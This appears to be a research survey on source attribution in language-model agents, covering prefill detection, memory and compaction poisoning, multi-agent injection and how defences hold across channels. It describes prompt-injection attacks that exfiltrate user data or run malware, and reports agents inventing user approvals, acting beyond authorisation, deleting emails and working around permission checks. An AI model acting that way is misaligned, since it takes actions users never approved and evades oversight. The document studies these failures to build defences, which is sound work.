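*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six open models, four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models, could distinguish words they had generated from words they were given. In each trial, the model receives a pair of words in which the second may be blank. It copies the second word if there is one, and otherwise generates a word it has not used before. It then rates how closely the two words are related, from 0 to 100. Finally, it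 labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

In both cases, the model writes the second word in its reply, so the assistant tag around that word does not distinguish them. To answer correctly, the model has to use the user's message, which contained either a word or a blank.

When asked immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. The researchers note that this was easy because the evidence was in the current exchange. The models did less well on supplied words, partly because they sometimes failed to copy them. With all four steps in one message, Gemma 3 12B wrote a different word in 63.2% of these trials, but it named the source correctly in all 53 trials where it had copied the word. With a separate message for each step, it miscopied 10.4% of the words and named the source correctly for 53.5% of those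 it had copied. Llama 3.3 70B got every source right with separate messages.

In the delayed test, the model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs without being asked about sources. It then saw the first word of each pair again and had to say whether it had been given the second word or had invented it. In half of the sessions, it also received feedback on its answers. The table shows the average accuracy of the six models.

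| Delayed test | Supplied words | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 66.4% | 47.6% |
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% |

These figures make the models look better at recognising supplied words than they are. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on supplied words and zero on its own. Without feedback, the models called supplied words external 76.3% of the time, but they also called their own words external 61.5% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues therefore also used a measure that separates discrimination from a preference for one answer:

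$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

The score is $z(H) - z(F)$, where $H$ is the share of its own words that a model calls internal, $F$ is the share of supplied words that it calls internal, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A model whose answers do not depend on the source scores zero, and a score of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a model that favours neither answer. Without feedback, most of the six models scored about zero. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, scoring 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions.

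Feedback showed the model whether its previous answer was right and what the correct source had been. On average, it removed the preference for "external" but left overall accuracy at about 57%. Gemma 3 12B began to swap the two answers. After 10 pairs, its score was −0.95, which means it called supplied words its own more often than it did words it had invented. A model with no information about the source would score about zero, so Gemma could still tell the two kinds of word apart to some extent but attached the labels the wrong way round. Ranjan and colleagues think it may have overreacted to being told it was wrong, though they did not examine its activations.

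Feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's score to 2.28 after 10 pairs, but the model then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A user could not have relied on its confidence to spot doubtful answers.

The comparison with human memory is limited because a person in such an experiment has to remember the pairs, whereas the models had the earlier conversation in their input and only needed to look up whether a word had been blank. However, the researchers left the maximum input length at their software's default, so the earliest pairs may have been cut from the input in longer sessions. If so, some of the errors were due to missing text rather than a failure to use it.

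### Words that Claude disowns

Anyone who controls the software around a model can insert words into the model's reply under the assistant tag, a technique called prefilling. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice words inserted this way.

Lindsey showed Claude a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then replaced Claude's answer with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, Claude typically called it an accident.

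The model could have reached this answer by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" was an unlikely response. Or it could have used activations from before the word appeared, which already contained information about what it was going to say. To separate these possibilities, Lindsey changed the earlier activations without changing the text. He recorded the activations when the model was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting direction to the activations at positions before the inserted word.

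With this change, Claude more often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the same direction later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 sentence-word pairs and used unrelated concepts as a further control. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

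Claude's answer therefore depended partly on its own earlier activations. These are better evidence than writing style because someone who inserts text cannot edit them directly. But they show only whether the model was likely to write a word, so inserted text that matches what the model was about to say could still pass as its own.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied this comparison in more detail in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether the beginning of its answer had been prefilled. They prefilled the start of an answer about haggis. Across five such topics, the probability that the model reported a prefill ranged from 56% to 99%.

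The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The text stayed the same, but the probability of a report fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen a food freely, swapping in activations from the haggis request could make it report a prefill that had never happened. These false reports occurred in all eight topics tested, though not at every time the researchers tried the swap.

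The swap could change the report even when it was made after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare the request with the answer only when it reports on them, rather than keeping a running record of who wrote each word.

### What gives an edited history away

Safety researchers often insert replies into a model's conversation history to see how it would continue from a rare or dangerous situation. If the model detects the insertion, its behaviour in the test may not match its behaviour in real use. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models detect such insertions.

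Researchers wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its previous text had come from someone else.

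Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged an unedited conversation. It did much better when the question gave more help, and with the most effective prompt it flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. The lower figures therefore partly reflect how the researchers asked. Warning models beforehand about possible insertions also helped, but led to more false alarms.

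In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in existing conversations and tested whether 14 models noticed. When the models were asked, Claude Opus 4.6 was best at distinguishing original replies from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, almost none of their replies mentioned a replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

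Much of the detection depended on surface cues. Anthropic's models flagged inserted reasoning far more often when another model had rephrased it, and detection fell when the inserted text imitated a model's own replies. This fits the earlier finding that models accept imitated reasoning as their own. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed how often it said the messages were not its own.

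Success was another misleading cue. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to label a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled nearly every coding session as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. No model was reliable across settings. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own coding sessions but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

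A high detection rate can be misleading without a comparison with the model's real text. When the inserted history showed an assistant behaving dangerously, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned it in 88% of cases. It may have recognised that it had not written the text, or it may have answered "not me" because the behaviour was so unlike how it is supposed to act. Wang and colleagues could not measure false alarms here, because it is hard to get the model to produce such behaviour itself.

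### Approvals that no user gave

The opposite mistake is for a model to attribute its own words to the user. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent listed five typos, then wrote a message saying they were all intentional and asking for the article to be deployed. It published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer questioned this, the agent insisted that he had written the message.

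A follow-up by Dwyer (2026), *Claude mixes up who said what*, collects similar cases from other users. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down an H100, an expensive AI processor, then claimed the user had given it. In another, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save its changes to the project's history) and treated its own question as approval.

On LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code invented user messages while monitoring training runs unsupervised. Between checks, it wrote itself a message that began with "Human:" and acted on it, sometimes changing how it monitored the runs. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter described a similar experience with Opus 4.6. Claude had asked whether to commit some changes, and a notice arrived that a background task had finished, followed by an approval that the commenter had not typed. Claude began to act on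 the approval. When the commenter stopped it and objected, Claude agreed that the message was not the user's and disregarded it.

A language model learns from text in which a question to a person is usually followed by that person's answer. If the model asks for approval and then loses track of whose turn it is, it is likely to write the approval itself. This would explain why several of the invented messages are replies the model was waiting for, but none of the accounts establishes the cause.

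Dwyer at first suspected that the software around the model had labelled the model's reasoning as a user message. In that case, the model correctly read a wrong tag. Others then reported similar problems in different products, including ChatGPT, often when a conversation was close to the maximum length, so a fault in Claude Code alone is less likely to be the full explanation. Ye and colleagues treat these cases as role confusion. They warn that an agent can give itself approval this way, because people use the user role to permit actions with serious consequences. The raw input, with its tags, would show which explanation is right in each case, but the screenshots users have shared show only the interface.

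Nobody appears to have published a rate for this mistake. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when the model gives itself permission to do something harmful. Such reports show that the mistake happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

The nearest official figure concerns a different problem. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with those in which the model started helper agents with permission checks turned off, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often models mistake their own text for the user's, because a model can overstate its permission without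 inventing a message from the user, and an invented message may lead to a harmless action that no monitor flags.

### Naming the speaker and acting on it

Identifying who wrote a text is a different ability from giving the text the right authority. An agent might act on an approval it wrote itself, yet say when asked that the user never gave one. Another might misremember who proposed a plan but always wait for a real user message before carrying it out. In Dwyer's case, the agent failed at both. In the commenter's case, the agent named the right source only after the user had denied writing the message, so its answer is little evidence that it could have done so without that hint.

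According to Ye and colleagues, many models deny having reasoned when asked, even though the reasoning is in their input and influences their answer. Some denials are accurate, however, because, as Young points out, the software for many reasoning models deletes earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message.

No study seems to have inserted an approval into a model's own turn and measured both whether the model acted on the approval and whom it named as the author. The closest work, by Wang and colleagues, is on preferences. They asked each model whether text had been inserted and also recorded whether it resisted the text by returning to its usual choice. Across eight models and all conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance rate was only 0.08. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 detected an insertion without resisting it, or resisted one without detecting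 it.

| Place of the inserted text | Flagged it but kept the inserted choice | Returned to its usual choice without flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Noticing an insertion and returning to the usual choice can still be related within a single model, despite the low correlation. For text inserted in the reasoning, the published percentages imply that Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in about two thirds of the cases it flagged and in just under 40% of the others. But the researchers asked about insertions only after the model had finished its answer, so noticing the insertion may not have caused the change. The model may instead have suspected the earlier text because it could see that it had changed its mind.

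The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether models flagged it, while its conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. A model with a strong preference for indie games may return to them no matter who argued for blockbusters, which is different from giving the text less authority because of its source.

G. and Lindsey found a similar separation inside Llama-3.1-70B. Besides asking for reports, they measured how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads a text:

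$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$, and $H$ is low when one token has most of the probability. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each had lower $H$ on its own answers than on those of the other four. Llama showed this difference whether the answers had an assistant tag, a user tag or no tag, so the difference did not depend on a correct label. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no difference.

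This automatic reaction is partly due to an internal signal of how surprising each token is. If reports of prefilling used the same signal, changing it should change the reports. To test this, the researchers split their activation swap into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty left the model's report unchanged, while the rest reproduced the full effect. Llama therefore uses different mechanisms to react to its own text and to report on it. This is only indirect evidence about how a model would treat an invented approval, because being less uncertain is not a decision about authority.

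Edelman and colleagues found that when text came from tools, the models' answers about its source matched their actions, but not once the injected text included instructions on how to answer.

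## Experiments with memory and messages from other agents

In the tests with edited histories, the inserted text stayed in the conversation where the model first read it. Long-running agents also copy text when they replace old parts of a conversation with a summary, save notes for later sessions or pass requests to one another. A copy's role tag depends on where the software puts it, whatever tag the original had.

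### One sentence under four labels

Suppose the library's assistant also reads the library's email, and a stranger writes that the library's magazine supplier has a new address for orders. The table shows what happens to this claim as it passes through an agent with long-term memory.

| Step | Label on the sentence | Authority it is likely to get |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the email | tool | none |
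| The software replaces the conversation so far with a summary | user, in many coding agents | user level |
| The assistant saves a note about the supplier | often no record of the source | none until the software loads it |
| A later session starts and the software loads the note | system, in common designs | system level |

By the last step, a stranger's claim has the highest authority in the conversation. This can happen even if the model reads every tag correctly, because the final tag marks the claim as part of its standing instructions. The source was lost during copying, before the model in the later session saw the claim.

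### Summaries in the user's place

When a conversation approaches the model's maximum input length, the software has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other agent programs does the same.

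Fei and colleagues measured the consequences for Progent, a defence that uses the user's latest message to decide which actions an agent may take and blocks the rest. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which the agent reads a record containing an injected payment instruction. When the summary was in the position of the latest user message, Progent's new list of permissions went beyond the old one in 21 of 30 cases and named the attacker's account in 16. When the same summary was supplied as a tool result, the permissions did not change in any of 28 cases. The contrast shows that a wrong tag can badly mislead a defence that relies on tags. It is not evidence that a model respected the tool tag, because Progent draws up its list from only the latest user message and the tool descriptions.

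The source of a statement can also be lost a step earlier, when the software prepares the conversation for the summariser. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026), who works at the security company Pixee, compared nine open-source coding agents. Five of them turn the whole conversation into one plain string, with a text label for each speaker, and leave similar labels inside documents unchanged. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field. Dabirsiaghi planted a false user approval in material that the agents read. In the first group, 87% to 100% of the summaries attributed the approval to the user. None did in the second group, although the summaries often kept the sentence and attributed it to a document.

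The summarising models in the first group followed the software's instruction to record what the user had approved. A rule in the prompt against following injected instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of the false attributions. Comparing the summary with the real user messages, which the software still had, caught 77% of them and wrongly downgraded 2% of the legitimate content.

Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code all kept the roles intact, but they insert the finished summary as a user message. The summary can therefore attribute information to its original source, with a phrase such as "according to a file", while the tag attributes it to the user. The model then has to resolve the conflict.

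### Notes that lose or invent a permission

Saved memories lose their sources in a similar way. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked open models with up to 14 billion parameters to write memories from material that included text by outsiders. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention sources, so these rates reflect a careless design, not the best the models could do. Filtering the memories for signs of an outside source failed because summarizing the material had already removed those signs.

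Xu and colleagues propose that copying should never raise authority:

$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_i \text{auth}(o_i)$

Here $q$ is a claim in a memory and the $o_i$ are the observations that support it. However the assistant worded the note about the magazine supplier, it would have no more authority than the stranger's email until the user confirmed it. The software must store the source in a separate field that the model cannot write to. In the researchers' tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got past this check when the source records were correct.

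Memories can also go wrong without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, gave seven models realistic office histories in which permissions changed over time. In one, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then later limits this to lunches. An accounting record, which cannot grant permissions, then lists the caterer under lunches and reception refreshments. The model writing the memory adds reception refreshments to the permission, and a second model, which sees only the memory, orders them.

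When the model writing the memory saw the whole history at once, the acting models carried out about 1% of unauthorised requests. When it updated the memory one block at a time without rereading earlier blocks, they carried out 14.9% with free-text memories and 27.7% with structured records. The structured records contained a false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and the acting models followed these false permissions in 99.0% of trials. The acting models had no other evidence about the case, and the researchers had chosen them because they acted correctly on correct memories, so the 99.0% measures how faithfully they used the memories they were given.

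Recording the source would prevent only some of these errors. A permission can come from the right approver and still have the wrong scope, or remain in memory after the approver has withdrawn it. An agent can also lose a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues cite a case from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting. The instruction was lost during a compaction, and the agent then deleted more than 200 messages that it was only supposed to review.

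### An email that waits in memory

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single email can plant a memory that does harm much later. A simulated assistant that can read and send email first reads the attacker's message, then completes up to 100 unrelated sessions, and finally helps the user with a sensitive matter such as taxes or health. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the user's personal details to the attacker.

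The researchers wrote the emails with an automated search that tried variants and kept the best ones for up to 40 rounds. They measured success rates on new cases with four kinds of memory. The table shows the rates after 100 unrelated sessions. For GPT-5, they reused the emails developed against GPT-5-mini.

| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts in the system prompt | 85% | 15% | 5% |
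| Facts extracted by a separate model | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in the input | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| None | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Das and colleagues point out that software typically loads memories into the system prompt, which models learn to trust. Defences that monitor tool results then miss the planted text, and training a model to follow its system prompt could even help the attacker. This describes the tags accurately, but the benchmark doesn't isolate their effect. GPT-5-mini was least vulnerable with the list in the system prompt, and Gemini was most vulnerable with a design that has no separate memory store. The designs also differ in what they save and how much of the original email survives. A direct test would load the same memory once under a system tag and once under a tool tag.

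Four defences at the memory layer had very different effects. The utility column gives Gemini's average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task when it used searchable pieces of past conversations. Its success rate without a defence was 99%.

| Defence | Attack success on Gemini, across memory types | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Save only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 89% |
| Save nothing after the assistant has read outside material | 0–5% | 71% |
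| Cut each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% |
| Block sending once outside material has entered the session, directly or through memory | 0% | 71% |

The three strong defences all use the software's own record of where text came from. The weak one limits the length of the text, and an attacker can write a shorter message. But applying the record of sources to a whole session can also block legitimate work. The last defence stops the assistant from reading an email and answering it in the same session, which is much of what people want an email assistant for. Saving only the user's messages reduces usefulness less on average, but Gemini's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.

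### Warnings, prohibitions and missing tools

A gentler approach lets the model read its memories but tells it how much to trust them. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tried this with two OpenAI models. In the first session, the agent finds a false company rule in a document collection and saves it. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the last session, the user asks for a project email, and the attack succeeds if the agent also sends it to the attacker's address. Leong changed only the last session.

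| Last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Recalled text carries a label that it is not validated | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt forbids acting on remembered rules | 100% | 0% |
| Recall tool removed | 0% | 74.7% |
| Recall tool present but returns nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Recall tool and document search removed | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows come from 50 runs per model in September 2026. The other rows come from an earlier collection with different settings and a fault in the memory software, so the size of the drop from 100% to 74.7% is uncertain.

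The label had no effect on either model. It marked the text as possibly unreliable but did not specify whether a remembered rule has authority to direct the agent. The prohibition did address authority, and GPT-5.1 obeyed it every time, so GPT-5.1 may have kept track of which rule came from memory. But the prohibition also limited email to addresses the user had given in the current session, and a model could follow that part by checking the address, without knowing where the rule came from. GPT-4.1-mini ignored both parts.

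Removing the recall tool did not protect GPT-5.1, because the model searched the documents again and found the original text. All 74 successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in that condition involved such a search. When the tool remained but reported that nothing was stored, neither model searched. Defending one channel can thus lead a model to retrieve the same text from another.

Leong also tested prompt rules on nine open models, including a rule to verify where recalled facts came from. The seven models whose results held up when repeated all still sent the email in every run.

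The wording a model used when saving the memory seems to have mattered more than a label added later. In an initial test of 29 versions of commercial models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each, but the user had asked only for a draft, and these models almost never sent any email. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs, Haiku 4.5 in 6 and GPT-5.6-sol in 5.

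For the last two models, the outcome depended on what the first session had saved in memory. Eleven of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding instruction in memory ended with an email to the attacker. None of the 8 runs whose saved note contained a warning or a request to verify the rule ended that way, nor did any of the 15 runs with no note of the address. Leong did not assign the wording of the notes, so greater caution by the model from the start of a run could explain both the careful note and the safe ending. Still, the pattern suggests that the best time for a model to record a doubt about a source is while the source is still in its context.

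### Orders and plain descriptions

The stranger's email about the magazine supplier states a false fact but gives no instruction, and it does harm when a librarian later asks the assistant to place an order. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied attacks of this kind on five memory systems, each with four models. The agents first processed a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar entries. The researchers then sent one planted message in each of 16 scenarios, and later made an ordinary request that the message was relevant to. The agents saved the planted content in about 98% of cases, and on average it changed their behaviour in about 60%.

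Ordinary injected commands, taken from AgentDojo, failed almost every time against three of the five systems. Against a fourth, MemoryOS, they worked in 1% to 22% of attempts, depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to retrieval. The agents saved the commands about as often as the other messages but seldom retrieved them, because the commands were not written to match a later request. The failures therefore don't show that the models spotted the attacks.

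The fifth system, ExpeL, saves records of past tasks as examples to learn from. It was the least vulnerable of the five to the researchers' own messages, at 28% to 63%, but it followed the injected commands in 92% of attempts. Torres and colleagues think it treats a remembered fact as one example among several but follows an authoritative command as written. The same memory system can therefore look the safest or the most dangerous, depending on how the attacker phrases the text.

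Phrasing affected one detector just as much. The researchers wrote each message in two versions, one as an order and the other as a polite request or a false statement of fact. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injections flagged 85% of the orders and 6% of the other versions. A separately trained filter flagged none of the messages.

The detector evidently relied on tone, which is a poor guide because a real manager's email may be full of orders and a false change of address can be polite. The instruction hierarchy doesn't help with the false address either, because the librarian is allowed to order magazines and no lower-ranking instruction conflicts with the request. The assistant's error is believing the wrong source about a fact, so even a model that gave tool text no authority could make it.

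Fei and colleagues found the same weakness in the models that write summaries. Recent models often flagged an injected instruction as suspicious but rarely flagged a false account number in a plain notice. In one test, the user had already said which account to pay the rent to, and a notice gave a different one. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the false account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did, while permissions based on the user's own words never allowed it.

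They also prove that better judgement of the text cannot close this gap. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system accepts a detail, such as an account number, from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. If the system sees only the text, then

$p_L - p_A \le \text{TV}(P_L, P_A)$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If the library's assistant accepts 95% of genuine address changes and the distance between genuine and forged notices is 0.1, it must accept at least 85% of the forgeries. An injected command is easier to catch because legitimate notices seldom contain anything like it, so the distance is large. For a well-made false notice, the assistant can beat this limit only by using information from outside the text, such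 as a verified sender.

Torres and colleagues' own defence partly does this. Before saving or using a memory, it scores the memory's source and signs of danger in its content. The strictest version cut the average success rate of the descriptive messages to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B. The attackers in this test did not know about the defence and did not try to get around it.

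### The same request from a user, a document and another agent

Messages between agents also restate earlier content. A coordinator reads a document, decides what needs doing and sends a helper an instruction in its own words. The helper sees only that message, not the document.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways a request to run malware on an agent's computer could reach the agent. The request came directly from a user, from a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. The researchers tested 18 models available in July 2025.

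| Models | User | Retrieved document | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | resisted | resisted | complied |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B | complied | resisted | complied |
| The other 15 | complied | complied | complied |
| Share that complied | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

These percentages are the share of models counted as vulnerable. The researchers tried six versions of the request up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied even once. A model that complied in one attempt out of ten would have about an 85% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 attempts ($1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$). The percentages therefore can't show that models obeyed other agents more often than users.

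The results are more informative for the three models that ran the command through one route but not another, although the routes differed in more than the sender. Messages from users and documents included text meant to persuade the model to run the command. The coordinator passed on only the command, so its message contained less that might raise suspicion. The helper's only job was to carry out the coordinator's instructions, so the coordinator's role was also much like a user's. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models inherently trust other agents, but their results are equally consistent with models trusting whoever assigns their work and reacting to suspicious phrasing.

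Separating these explanations would require giving a helper the same message, task and tools, and changing only whether the message carries a user's name or an agent's. Newer studies vary other things. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that, in a system of six agents, attacks through poisoned documents succeeded 48% of the time, and attacks that spread from one agent to the rest succeeded 28% of the time. The two routes used different attacks, so the gap is weak evidence about whom the agents trusted. The spreading attacks were more damaging because a single compromised agent then affected the whole system.

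In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one simulated agent asked another an unsafe question, and the researchers varied which had the higher status. Agents with lower status complied more often. Status was part of the scenario, much like that of the chief executive and the intern in *Control Illusion*, and an attacker could claim it in a message. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that made-up agreement among other agents can also steer a model's answers. None of this work repeats the comparison of the three routes, so the 2025 figures are weak evidence of how the latest models would behave.

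### Whether other agents have a rank

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, what an agent may ask for depends on its role in the conversation. Neither OpenAI's six levels of authority nor Anthropic's list of principals has a separate category for other agents.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes three trust labels for text, from lowest to highest: untrusted, agent and trusted. The software fixes the label when it saves the text. An agent's note takes the label of its least trusted source, up to a maximum of agent. Repeating a claim or passing it through a trusted tool doesn't raise its label. Only the user's fresh approval of a specific action, or confirmation by enough independent trusted sources, can raise it.

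The same rule, applied to messages between agents, would separate two kinds of request that a helper now receives under one user tag. If the library's coordinator asked for last month's magazine orders because a librarian wanted them, the request could carry the librarian's authority. If the stranger's email led the coordinator to ask for a change to the supplier's address, the request would stay untrusted. The software would have to send the helper a record of where each part of the request came from, along with the coordinator's words.

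## How well defences hold when an attack changes channel

A company that builds on another company's model usually can't retrain it, but it can defend it by changing the prompts and software around it. Most of these defences act at one point in the input, so an attacker may get past them by sending the same text through another channel. The table lists five common kinds and where each acts.

| Defence | How it works | Channels it touches |
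|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text (spotlighting) | Software puts delimiters around outside text, or alters the text itself, so that the model can see where it begins and ends | usually tool results and retrieved documents |
| Repeating the request | Software adds the user's request again after a tool result | mainly tool results |
| Hiding unneeded tools | A model picks the tools that the request calls for, and software withholds the rest | tool descriptions, and the results of the hidden tools |
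| Classifiers | A separate program labels text as an attack or as harmless, and software blocks the attacks | whichever text the developer sends to the classifier |
| Stricter prompts | The developer tells the model to ignore commands in outside text | any channel that the wording covers |

In the library example, the developer could put delimiters around the opening-hours page, or hide the email tool when a reader only asks for the closing time. Neither would protect against a false note in the assistant's memory.

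### Three defences on two channels

Sakib and colleagues, who compared attacks placed in tool results with attacks placed in tool descriptions, also tested whether defences work equally well against both. They ran three of AgentDojo's ready-made defences on three models in the banking tasks, using the same pairs of user task and attack each time. The last column shows how many user tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

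| Defence | Attack success, tool results | Attack success, tool descriptions | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Request repeated | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Unneeded tools hidden | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

In a test limited to tool results, repeating the request would seem to stop more than two fifths of the attacks that used to succeed. But whoever controls a tool can usually write its description as well as its results, and will use whichever works better. Sakib and colleagues measure this with the higher of the two rates:

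$R_{\text{worst}} = \max(\text{ASR}_{\text{result}},\ \text{ASR}_{\text{description}})$

This figure is 51.1% with no defence and 54.6% with the request repeated. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that repeating the request protects against the attack.

Spotlighting fails on tool descriptions because the delimiters go around text that arrives while the agent is working, and the descriptions are in the input from the start. Extending the delimiters to them would be awkward, because descriptions consist largely of legitimate instructions for using the tool. If the model ignored all instructions inside the delimiters, it would also ignore the ones it needs. Sakib and colleagues tested only delimiters, so their result doesn't cover stronger kinds of spotlighting, such as putting a special character between all the words of an outside text.

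Hiding tools worked on both channels because the attacker's tool never reached the model. This depends on the attacker controlling a tool that the task doesn't need. If the library's page-fetching tool had a malicious description, the filter would have to keep it, or the assistant couldn't look up the opening hours. The loss of useful work suggests that the filter also removed tools that the agents needed. (The percentages in the last column fit a total of 48 tasks, so the small gains from the other two defences come to only two and four tasks.)

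A developer can find out which channel most needs protecting with a few trial attacks. Sakib and colleagues tried a few attacks on undefended models through both channels, then used the more successful channel for the remaining tasks. After five trial pairs, attacks through the chosen channel succeeded 44.1% of the time. Always using tool results gave a success rate of 37.5%, and knowing the better channel in advance would have given 46.5%.

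### Prompts and classifiers for agents in a terminal

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on command-line agents whose only tool runs one command at a time. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, with instructions injected into file names, file contents, configuration files, archives and program output. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models.

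The researchers compared the defences using five models, 20 of the attacks and up to ten tasks in which agents had been especially vulnerable, so the rates are much higher than in the full benchmark.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Stricter prompt with reminders | 14.3% |
| Labelled delimiters | 25.7% |
| Outside text paraphrased | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
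| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |

The stricter prompt puts the user's task in brackets and tells the model to follow only the bracketed text. A short reminder of this rule follows the output of every command. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two parts of the defence.

Delimiters did much better in INFUSE than in the AgentDojo test, where they lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results by less than one percentage point. Unlike the AgentDojo version, the INFUSE version names the kind of source in each label, such as a file, and puts a warning not to follow instructions from untrusted data right after the text. The models, tasks and attacks also differ, so neither result shows how well delimiters work in general.

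In the paraphrasing defence, the agent's own model rewrote outside text as neutral information before the agent read it. This made GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B slightly more vulnerable, by 2.5 and 4.9 points. Rewriting may turn an instruction into a statement that the project requires a certain step, and an agent may act on that as readily as on a command.

Developers commonly use the Qwen Guard and Llama Guard models to screen chats for unsafe content. Many of the INFUSE attacks request what looks like routine software work, such as changing a version number or a line in a configuration file. A classifier trained on dangerous conversations is unlikely to flag such requests. The researchers specifically asked the classifiers whether the text was trying to override instructions, so a poor choice of question doesn't fully explain the missed attacks.

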